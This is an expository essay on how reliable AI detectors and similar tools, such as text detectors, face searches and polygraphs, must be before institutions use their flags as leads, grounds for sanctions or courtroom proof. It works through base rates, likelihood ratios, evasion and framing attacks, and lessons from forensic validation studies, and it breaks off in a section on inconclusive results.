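# Reliability standards for AI detectors used as evidence against people who try to evade them

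## What a detector's output says, and what changes when someone wants to defeat it

An AI detector is a program that learns from examples to sort items or people into categories. Some detectors separate genuine recordings from synthetic ones or human-written essays from machine-written ones, and others judge whether two photographs show the same face. Police forces, universities, public agencies and online platforms use the output for purposes ranging from prompting a second look at a file to supporting testimony in a criminal trial. Many of the people whose work or faces are checked would like to defeat the detector, and a few would like to use it against someone else. A detector's error rates may therefore be quite different when someone is working against it than in ordinary use.

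### From item to flag

A detector outputs a numerical score rather than a verdict. It computes the score from features of the item. For text, a common feature is how predictable the words are to a language model. A person then chooses a threshold, and the software flags every item that scores above it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, chose theirs in a common way. They ran their detectors on scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, which people must have written, and set the threshold so that 1% of those abstracts scored above it.

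In practice, a decision based on a detector often depends on two thresholds, one built into the detector and one set by its user. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, used the commercial text detector Pangram to enforce a rule that people must substantially write the papers in one of its tracks. Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI text, and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that every window exceeded 0.75, not that a machine wrote every word. The track's chairs then set their own thresholds for that share. When they shrank the windows to about 100 words, the proportion of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, with the same papers and the same detector. The smaller windows also missed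 some AI-generated papers. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had generated as a test, three now scored below 90%, while all ten had reached that threshold under the default setting.

Lowering a detector's threshold flags more guilty people but also more innocent ones, and raising it flags fewer of both. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, assuming a lie detector more accurate than the research supported. With a low threshold, the test catches 8 spies and fails 1,598 loyal employees. With a high threshold, it fails only 39 loyal employees but catches only 2 spies. British police faced the same tradeoff in 2024, when their national body raised the threshold on a face-search system because it was biased against women, Black people and younger people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK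 police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the body reversed the change a month later.

Better software can ease this trade-off, but only up to a limit. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers an ideal detector that knows the exact probability of every possible text under a human source and under an AI source. If the two sources are equally common, its average error is still ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. TV is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Where they overlap, the text alone cannot establish which source produced it. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) adds that a university does not know how each student writes, so any text-only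 detector that catches a useful share of AI text will also accuse some students whose prose resembles a model's. The formula does not determine how large the overlap is, and in some settings it may be small. Schnell cites a detector built for the essays of one standardised exam that separated human from ChatGPT text almost perfectly.

Changing the threshold also doesn't fix a poorly defined category. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* defines a false positive as fully human-written text that the software identifies as AI-generated. Under that definition, flagging a student's own essay after light AI polishing doesn't count as a false positive, even where the rules allow polishing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged about 80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.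 The NeurIPS chairs saw no flags on proofread or lightly copy-edited passages, but they tested only ten samples. Which result applies to a classroom probably depends on how much editing counts as "light" there.

### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and 500 of them are machine-written. The detector flags 90% of the machine-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones.

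| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-written | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Five measures come out of these counts.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | machine-written essays ÷ all essays | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Detection rate | flagged machine-written ÷ all machine-written | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% |
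| False positive rate | flagged human-written ÷ all human-written | 95 ÷ 9,500 = 1% |
| Share of correct flags | flagged machine-written ÷ all flagged | 450 ÷ 545 = 83% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | detection rate ÷ false positive rate | 90% ÷ 1% = 90 |

The 50 machine-written essays that got through are false negatives, or misses.

In this example, 17% of the detector's flags are wrong, about one in six, even though it flags only 1% of honest students. People often mistake that 1% false positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because this detector classifies 98.6% of essays correctly and a program that never flagged anything would score 95%.

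The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag should change someone's opinion. Here it is 90, because a flag is 90 times more probable if a machine wrote the essay than if a person did. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a flag are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. The odds that a given essay is machine-written are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19, before the test. After a flag they are 90 to 19, which again gives a probability of 83%.

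The ratio is useful because it does not change with the proportion of cheats, as long as the two error rates hold. The share of flags that are correct rises with the base rate. With the same detector, it is 48% at a base rate of 1% and 96% at 20%. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of error rates in *Heads we win, tails you lose*. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), a Canadian working group's advice against text detectors, concludes from their example that an identical flag can be less reliable than a coin toss or more than 95% reliable, and that the university cannot know which because it does not know how many of its students cheat.

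False positives matter more to an accused person than missed detections because they affect the ratio more. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts the ratio only from 90 to 100, while halving the false positive rate doubles it to 180. The score a detector displays is different from all five of these numbers. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a percentile, a fraction of sentences, or a model score rescaled to look like a probability, and that converting it into the probability that a student cheated requires assuming a base rate.

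### Lead, sanction, proof

The 95 wrongly flagged students are in very different positions depending on what the university does next.

An institution might treat a flag as a lead, a reason to look further. British police say they use face searches this way, about 25,000 times a month. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), results "are not evidential and are treated as intelligence". A trained operator compares the images by eye, and investigators must look for corroboration before they act. An error at this stage does little harm if the follow-up is good. The National Research Council noted that medicine tolerates imperfect screening tests largely because a more accurate test can follow, and that no such test exists to follow the polygraph. Text detectors have much the same problem. Mount Royal University contrasts them with plagiarism software, which points to a source that teacher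 and student can both read. A lead can also harm the person it points to. Wilding and Boffey describe Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom police cameras in London misidentified, and who says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

A flag can also be grounds for a sanction. NeurIPS rejected 178 papers with no ordinary right of appeal, 77 of them on the detector's score alone. For the other 101, the chairs combined a lower score with another factor, such as the author's declaration that they had used no AI. For a further 123 papers, the chairs let authors submit version histories to show that the work was their own. A university that punished students on the flag alone would punish all 95 innocent students in the example, whereas one that treated it as a reason to investigate would need to talk to them. How many wrong flags an institution can tolerate therefore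 depends on how it uses them.

The most demanding use of a detector's output is as proof at trial, where one side offers it to a judge or jury as a reason to believe something about a particular person. Lawyers distinguish admissibility, which is whether the court may hear the evidence, from weight, which is how much the fact-finder (the judge or jury deciding what happened) should rely on it. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) describes American trial judges as gatekeepers who consider, among other things, a method's known error rate. The party offering the evidence, its proponent, has to show that it meets the rules. The burden of proof is separate. It determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open, and how sure the decision-maker must be. NeurIPS put the burden on its authors, while in a criminal trial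 the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, and in misconduct hearings at universities such as Mount Royal, the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

If 5% of essays are machine-written, 83% of flags are correct, which comfortably meets the balance-of-probabilities standard. But with the same likelihood ratio of 90, if fewer than 1 in 91 essays are machine-written, a flagged essay is, without other evidence, more likely to be human-written.

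### When the tested population reacts

The same arithmetic applies to a blood test, but a disease does not change because a hospital has bought a new assay. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal account of this difference, with spam as its main example. Simple filters worked well at first. Then spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, engineers adjusted the filters, and spammers found new tricks. Data can drift for many reasons, but here it changes in response to the classifier itself.

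The spammer's punctuation is a plain case of evasion, which means altering an item so that the detector misses it. Dalvi and colleagues model the evader as someone who looks for the alteration that takes the least effort to bring the score under the threshold, and who makes it if getting through is worth the effort. People seem to underrate how a policy can change the detection rate that justified it. If a university moves from using flags as leads to using them as grounds for expulsion, getting through is worth more, so more people will disguise their work and the detection rate may fall.

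Suppose evasion cuts the detection rate in the essay example from 90% to 30%. The detector now catches 150 machine-written essays and still flags the same 95 human ones. The share of correct flags falls from 83% to 61%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 30. Some students' evasion has weakened the evidence against every flagged student, including those who never tried to evade detection.

Detection rates can collapse even when nobody is trying to defeat the detector. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts, and trained each detector only on versions earlier than the one it was tested on. Detection stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but it fell from above 99% to 3.8% after a single release by Meta, with the false positive rate still set at 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore fell from about 99 to about 4. A writer may be able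 to evade such a detector just by switching models.

A flag can still be strong evidence when the detection rate is low. In the same study, Pangram missed 79.8% of the rewrites by that Meta model but flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000, and still above 180 at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for false positives, so a Pangram flag was strong evidence on that material. However, the material was published English prose from one journal, and nobody had tampered with the human abstracts.

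Misses are also hard to count once a detector is in use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on essays submitted before ChatGPT, but could not estimate misses because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. People who evade detection are also unlikely to be a random sample of the guilty. The National Research Council worried most about countermeasures by major security threats, who have the strongest incentive to use them and the resources to use them well.

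Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary can alter only guilty items. An adversary who can also alter innocent items can frame someone by deliberately making a detector flag an innocent person's item. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) studied a system that Apple had announced for recognising known child abuse images by a short numerical fingerprint. Using photographs of dogs in place of the listed images, they showed that slight changes to a harmless picture could give it the fingerprint of a listed one. Someone who got such a picture onto another person's phone could make the system flag the phone's owner. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes a bulk version, in which an attacker overwhelms the system with false alarms by spreading harmless files that trigger them.

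A false positive rate from ordinary testing doesn't limit how often a detector will flag human writing that someone has altered to trigger it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set text detectors to flag 1% of clean human writing and found that some flagged up to 100% of human writing once it was altered. If somebody altered 100 of the human-written essays in the example so that the detector flagged every one, false flags would rise from 95 to 194, and the overall false positive rate would still look low, at about 2%. But the rate for those 100 students would be 100%, and the flag alone would not distinguish them from the 450 who cheated.

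## Deciding what a flag may be used for and how often it may be wrong

An institution can first decide what will happen to a person after a flag, then how sure it must be before doing that, and then what false positive rate it can accept. This is safer than starting from the error rates a vendor quotes and deciding how to use flags that reliable.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a decision-maker must either punish someone or let them go, and thinks the person is guilty with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of punishing an innocent person and C_FN the cost of missing a guilty one. Punishing is a mistake only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of letting the person go is p × C_FN. Punishment therefore has the lower expected cost only if

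p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this use of decision theory to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969). Kaplan's version requires someone to put numbers on the outcomes and compare one person's losses with another's, though course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that it doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian.

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. That seems about right for an ordinary civil dispute, where wrongly making a defendant pay £1,000 is roughly as bad as wrongly leaving the claimant £1,000 short. If punishing an innocent person is 10 times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

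The ratio of ten comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Judges like to quote such ratios but, as Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) complain, will not define "reasonable doubt". Two defendants in cases with identical facts can then get different verdicts because their juries understood the phrase differently.

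Blackstone's ratio could describe how bad the two mistakes are or how often they happen. A detector could catch only 50 of the 500 machine-written essays in the earlier example, wrongly flag 45 honest students, and still meet the ratio as a count of mistakes, because it would miss ten guilty students for every innocent one it flagged. But only 50 of its 95 flags would be correct. Missing more cheats makes it easier to meet the ratio as a count, so the ratio is more useful as a statement of how much worse it is to flag an innocent student than to miss a guilty one.

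Many lawyers and philosophers object to putting any number on proof. One objection is that a high probability of guilt isn't enough to prove it. Suppose a university knows that 95% of a class cheated in an exam but doesn't know which students did. Each student is then 95% likely to be guilty, yet few people would accept punishing one picked at random. Philosophers call this the proof paradox, and Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, treats it as central to whether proof is only about probability. Flags raise a similar worry, because the 83% probability that a flagged student cheated depends partly on how many other students cheat, which that student can't control.

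Other critics think fact-finders should compare the two sides' explanations instead of measuring either against a number. Some evidence also suggests that people don't have a stable number to apply. Jurors' answers imply different thresholds depending on whether researchers ask how certain they must be to convict or how good or bad each possible verdict would be. The numerical approach still has defenders, including Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*.

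These objections seem stronger against giving a jury a number than against using one to configure software. A university that sets a threshold for 10,000 essays has accepted some number of false flags, whether or not it works out how many. The proof paradox still seems a good reason not to punish anyone on a flag alone, since an interview or a version history gives evidence about what that particular student did.

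The rule for weighing errors also works for milder decisions. If interviewing an innocent student is a tenth as bad as missing a cheat, an interview is justified when the chance that the student cheated is above 1/11, or about 9%. Flags that are correct 83% of the time easily meet that threshold, but they fall short of the 91% that Blackstone's ratio would require for punishment.

### From a required probability to an error rate

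Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N items, a detector correctly flags N·b·d and wrongly flags N·(1 − b)·f. The share of correct flags, q, is therefore

q = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Solving for f gives the highest false positive rate at which a share q of the flags will be correct:

f = d·b·(1 − q) / (q·(1 − b)).

In the essay example, b is 5% and d is 90%. If the university wants 95% of its flags to be correct, it can tolerate a false positive rate of about 0.25%, or 24 wrongly flagged essays instead of 95. For 99%, the limit is about 0.05%, or roughly five essays. The table below gives the limit for other base rates, keeping the detection rate at 90%.

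| Base rate | Half of flags correct | 91% correct | 95% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.005% | 0.0009% |

An institution rarely knows its base rate, so it should probably use the lowest figure it finds plausible. It should also use the detection rate it expects against people who are trying to evade the detector. At a base rate of 5%, if evasion cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30%, the highest false positive rate that keeps 95% of flags correct falls from 0.25% to 0.08%. Showing that a detector meets such a limit takes a large validation study.

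A detector that misses the limit can still contribute to a decision if there is other evidence. If the odds before the test are 1 to 19, reaching a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, takes a combined likelihood ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. The detector's ratio is 90, so the rest of the investigation must contribute a further factor of about 4, or about 21 for a 99% probability. Multiplying the ratios works only if the new evidence doesn't share the detector's errors. A second text detector may well share them, because both could misclassify the same plain, predictable prose as machine-written.

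In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. In the example, a small office network produces a million log records and has two intrusions each day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, the share falls to 58% with a more realistic detection rate of 70%. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real.

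Axelsson was mainly concerned with the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Security specialists had known since at least the 1940s that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Besides harming innocent people, a high false positive rate can therefore help guilty ones.

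One response is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting helps most when false alarms are random. If a student's ordinary style triggers a text detector, the second and third flags may add very little evidence to the first.

### The polygraph

The polygraph is probably the longest-running detector used against people with a strong reason to beat it, though it isn't an AI detector. It dates from the 1920s. It records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

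In 2003 the National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests, with particular attention to screening government employees. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that among people untrained in countermeasures such tests could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". That almost certainly overstates the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, because volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose and researchers in the field often can't establish independently who was lying.

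Screening is harder still because its questions are less specific. An investigator can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised, and an honest employee may not know what counts. The council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

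The hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies shows how much this matters. The counts below are the council's, and the rates are calculated from them.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail, towards being a spy | 5 | 51 |
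| Likelihood ratio of a pass, towards being loyal | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The high threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, yet 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. When the test is set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. That number would have to fall to 8 for even half of the people who fail to be spies. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it for screening in federal agencies.

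These figures assume that nobody is trying to beat the test. The National Research Council found that people can use physical or mental means to alter every signal a polygraph measures, and that some techniques had let liars pass under laboratory conditions. The research did not show whether these liars could also fool an examiner trained to look for countermeasures, or whether innocent people could use countermeasures to improve their own chances of passing. Agencies therefore could not say how accurate the test was against the people they most wanted to catch.

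Some evidence also suggested that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty. If so, the false positive rate may be highest for the people whom investigators suspect most, and a failed test would partly reflect the suspicion that led to it.

The council still thought that screening might deter spies and prompt confessions. Those benefits depend on what people believe about the polygraph rather than on its accuracy. Overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. The council advised that if agencies used the polygraph, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should never be the basis for action against an employee.

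American courts had already grown wary of the polygraph. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman, Edward Scheffer, wanted to use a polygraph result in his defence. An Air Force examiner had found "no deception" when he denied using drugs since enlisting, but a urine test had found methamphetamine. A military rule excluded all polygraph evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule did not violate the right to present a defence, partly because scientists did not agree that the polygraph was reliable. The table gives another reason for caution, since 80% of guilty people pass at the high threshold and a pass is therefore hardly evidence of innocence.

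Most American courts still exclude polygraph results, although New Mexico has admitted them under certain conditions since 1975. But the federal government still uses polygraphs to screen employees, running tens of thousands of tests a year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had tested about 50 Joint Staff officers while looking for the source of leaks to the press.

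A leak hunt has a higher base rate than routine screening, but a failed polygraph would still be weak evidence of guilt. Suppose exactly one of the 50 officers was the leaker and the polygraph performed as well as it does in the low-threshold column. About eight innocent officers would fail, and the leaker would have an 80% chance of failing, so only about one failure in eleven would be the leaker's. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on a 27-year CIA career to warn about the certainty such tests can seem to convey.

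The Pentagon now wants to add AI to lie detection. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a request for $30.3 million over five years, which Congress had not approved by late September. The project would use contactless sensors to take readings and machine learning to score the results. One earlier prototype measured heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and another tracked head movement, skin temperature and pore activity.

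Better scoring may help a little. In 2003 the National Research Council thought computers might extract more information from polygraph records, though nobody had yet shown this in research or practice. It expected only modest gains from improving the technique, because fear and anxiety produce the same bodily responses in honest people as in liars. A better algorithm still has to use the same ambiguous signals unless the new sensors measure something more informative. Countermeasures also remain a problem, since, as the lie-detection researcher Sophie van der Zee told MIT Technology Review, "if you know how it works, you can beat it".

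### One fixed rate or a sliding scale

A single limit for every detector, such as a 1% false positive rate, would be simpler. Vendors could test against it, and outsiders could check the results. An institution also couldn't excuse a bad detector by insisting that missed cases were unusually harmful there.

The polygraph example is a serious problem for this proposal. At the high threshold, the polygraph has a false positive rate of 0.4%, well within the 1% limit, but 95% of the people it accuses are innocent. The limit would be even less useful on Axelsson's network, where only about one alarm in 700 would be real if the detector had a 1% false positive rate and a 70% detection rate. In the essay example, 83% of flags are correct at the same false positive rate only because cheating is much more common than espionage or hacking.

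Requiring a fixed share of flags to be correct would account for differences in base rate, but not for differences in the consequences of a flag. Requiring 95% everywhere would stop the university from using its flags to decide whom to interview, and it would let a court imprison people on evidence that is wrong one time in twenty. The law already partly avoids this problem by using different standards of proof for civil and criminal cases, though legal philosophers disagree about how flexible each standard should be.

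The cost rule leads more naturally to a sliding scale. The cost ratios below are only illustrative, and the last two columns use the base rate and detection rate from the essay example.

| What follows a flag | Cost of a wrongful flag relative to a miss | Required probability of guilt | Highest false positive rate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An informal conversation | 1 to 10 | 9% | 47% | 1.9 |
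| A minor, reversible penalty | 1 to 1 | 50% | 4.7% | 19 |
| A failed course or lost job | 10 to 1 | 91% | 0.47% | 190 |
| Expulsion or prison | 99 to 1 | 99% | 0.05% | 1,881 |

The essay detector's ratio of 90 is good enough for the uses in the first two rows of the table, but those in the last two need more evidence. The table's standard for conversations is too lenient, because it would allow a detector that flagged 47% of honest students, which would waste a lot of everyone's time.

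A more awkward weakness of the scale is that higher stakes often make it worse to miss a guilty person as well as to punish an innocent one. If both errors become worse by the same factor, the required probability doesn't change. If an agency decides that missing a spy is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly dismissing a loyal employee, the required probability falls to about 0.1%. At the polygraph's low threshold, 0.5% of those who fail are spies, so the rule would apparently justify dismissing all 1,606 people who fail.

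That conclusion seems absurd, mainly because the calculation compares dismissal only with doing nothing. The agency could investigate the 1,606 people instead. If it did so reasonably well, it would find many of the spies without dismissing nearly 1,600 innocent people. So if missing a guilty person could do great harm, that is usually a reason to investigate more people, and a much weaker reason to punish them on less evidence. Some people would go further and say that an innocent person's claim not to be punished is no weaker when punishing them would benefit everyone else.

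It makes sense to base the scale mainly on what the consequence does to an innocent person. Institutions will be tempted to describe consequences as milder than they are. For example, if an officer loses a promotion while under investigation for a failed polygraph, the investigation is already a sanction and needs the stricter standard. Heavier consequences also encourage evasion, which further lowers the tolerable false positive rate.

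Even a sensible scale of false positive rates doesn't limit the number of innocent people flagged, because that number also depends on how much is checked. At 0.05%, a university checking 9,500 honest essays wrongly flags about five, while a platform checking 10 million honest posts flags 5,000. The university can meet with five students, but a platform that can't examine 5,000 disputed cases properly needs a lower false positive rate, a narrower search or a milder consequence.

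## Designing a validation study: what the reform of forensic science taught

A university that requires its AI detector to flag no more than 0.25% of honest essays has to test whether the detector meets that limit. Forensic scientists needed to measure error rates for fingerprint, bullet and hair comparisons in the same way, but for most of the twentieth century they hardly tried. Their later efforts, though sometimes clumsy, are probably the best guide to testing an AI detector.

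### The reports of 2009 and 2016

DNA testing gave scientists a way to check older forensic methods. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes some of the results. In 2002, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on hairs from 170 comparisons that the bureau's examiners had made under a microscope. In 11% of the comparisons where the examiners had declared a match, the hairs came from different people. A later review of trial testimony found that 26 of 28 FBI hair examiners had made scientifically invalid statements.

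In 2009 the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The council suggested that many of the field's problems arose because investigators had devised many of its methods as rough aids to solving crimes. *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026), a New Jersey Supreme Court opinion, lists some of the council's criticisms of fingerprint comparison. Examiners analyse a print, compare it with a suspect's, evaluate the similarity and ask a colleague to verify the result. The council thought this procedure too broad to ensure that two examiners would reach the same answer, and experienced examiners did not always agree even with their own past conclusions. It also found that there were too few studies to show how reliable firearms comparison was.

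PCAST's 2016 report set two requirements for forensic methods, foundational validity and validity as applied. Foundational validity means that a method can be reliable in principle. It requires a consistent procedure and more than one independent study measuring how often the method produces false matches and how often it finds true ones. Validity as applied means that someone used the method reliably in the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can do the work, followed the procedure, and shown that the test samples resemble the evidence in the case. A deepfake detector could have foundational validity for clean studio recordings and still be of little use to a court assessing a muffled voicemail.

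A forensic method can measure something precisely and still lack foundational validity. From the 1960s the FBI compared the chemical make-up of bullets to judge whether they came from the same box. In 2004 the National Research Council found that the chemical analysis was sound but didn't justify that inference, partly because a single batch of indistinguishable lead could produce from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets. The FBI dropped the method the next year. Text detectors may have a similar weakness, since software can measure exactly how predictable an essay is without establishing that a machine wrote it.

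PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but with a higher false positive rate than most jurors would expect. Firearms comparison did not meet that standard because only one study had tested it properly, and bite-mark comparison was far from meeting it. PCAST also said that a false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower depending on the use. In the essay example, a 5% rate would produce 475 false flags and only 450 correct ones, so the limit for that use should be much lower.

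Some practitioners resisted reform. A working group of firearms examiners answered the 2009 report by saying it already knew about the problems and was working on them. Other forensic scientists worried that studying examiners' errors and biases would distract from developing objective methods. Prosecutors have tended to point to experience. In a brief to the state's highest court, the State of New Jersey (2026) relied on the "strong track record" of fingerprint evidence and years of agreement among judges.

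Experience is weaker evidence of accuracy in forensic science than in most professions. Unlike a surgeon, who usually finds out whether the patient recovered, a fingerprint examiner rarely learns whether a match was correct, and so can't use past cases to estimate or reduce their error rate. After hearing from its critics, PCAST (2017) issued an addendum maintaining that only empirical testing can show how reliable a subjective method is.

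### How a black-box study works

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners a series of comparisons and count the wrong answers, without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST wanted such studies for methods that depend on human judgment, because nobody can inspect an examiner's reasoning step by step. It generally preferred automated methods, partly because scientists can check each step separately. An AI detector is automated, but its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular score, so it needs black-box testing too.

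Researchers running a validation study start with items whose true origin they know. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) tested firearms examiners on bullets and cartridge cases that FBI staff had fired from 49 handguns. They barcoded each specimen so that they could later check every answer against the gun that had fired it.

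Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. Chumbley and colleagues had one group correspond with the examiners and a separate group prepare and score the specimens. This separation matters because expectations affect what examiners see. In a small 2006 experiment, researchers gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match five years earlier, but led them to believe it was a pair that the FBI had notoriously and wrongly declared a match. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

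Examiners can also work out answers from the design of a test. In four firearms studies, every questioned bullet or cartridge case came from one of the guns supplied for comparison, so participants could do well by choosing the closest match. They made 2 false matches in 10,230 answers. In a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory, the right gun could be missing, as in a real case, and examiners made 22 false matches in 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. A text detector's test is similarly easy if it includes only unedited human essays and raw chatbot output.

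The test items should be as hard as those in real cases. When the FBI and the non-profit Noblis tested fingerprint examiners for a study published in 2011, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for near-matches to use as the non-matching pairs. This imitates what happens when police find a suspect by searching a database. Such a search is good at finding the guilty person's print, but also at finding a very similar print from an innocent person, and face searches carry the same risk.

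People with no stake in the result should run or oversee the study. The Ames Laboratory study met this condition, but the 2011 fingerprint study did not, because the FBI was testing a method that its laboratory used. Chumbley and colleagues' study was also partly the FBI's, although it excluded the bureau's examiners.

Finally, the researchers should choose their analysis in advance and report every result. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away embarrassing errors, and in fingerprint research doing so has changed an estimate sixfold.

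### What the fingerprint studies found

PCAST found only two properly designed studies of fingerprint examiners. In one, from 2011, 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints. The other came from the Miami-Dade police in 2014. The table gives PCAST's figures for pairs that came from different people and on which examiners reached a conclusion. If the true false positive rate were above the upper bound, a study would find so few errors less than 5% of the time.

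| Study | False matches | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| FBI retest of 75 examiners, 2012 | 0 of 476 | 0% | 0.63% (1 in 160) |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of the 42 false matches in their study were probably clerical errors, but couldn't be certain. PCAST objected to excluding them after the fact. That seems right, since a clerical error can also send an innocent person to prison. Even the 0.17% false-match rate in the 2011 study is far higher than the public imagines. Mock jurors in one experiment put the chance of a false fingerprint match at about 1 in 5.5 million.

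The Justice Department thought the Miami-Dade error rate was unlikely to apply to the FBI, because a second examiner there checks the first one's work. It suggested multiplying the two examiners' error rates, so that if each was wrong 1 time in 100, both would be wrong 1 time in 10,000. PCAST replied that this assumes the errors are independent, but that a confusing pair of prints may well mislead both examiners.

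*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) gives the department some support. It covers 156 examiners and prints from the FBI's newer and larger database. The examiners declared a false match in 0.2% of comparisons of prints from different people, or roughly 0.3% of those on which they reached a conclusion, which is close to the 2011 result. No two examiners made the same false match, but they were working separately. In real cases the second examiner often knows what the first one decided, and PCAST knew of no laboratory whose checks were fully blind.

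One participant made most of the false matches in the 2025 study. Without that person, the measured false match rate would have been less than half as high. An average over many examiners may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate of the one who testifies. This is why PCAST wanted laboratories to keep testing each examiner, ideally by slipping test items into ordinary casework.

### When the answer is "inconclusive"

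Firearms examiners can call a comparison a match, an exclusion or inconclusive, and critics and defenders of firearms evidence disagree about how to treat the inconclusive answers. In Chumbley and colleagues' study, 46% of the answers were inconclusive. The researchers kept those comparisons in the total but did not count them as errors, and reported false positive rates below 1%.

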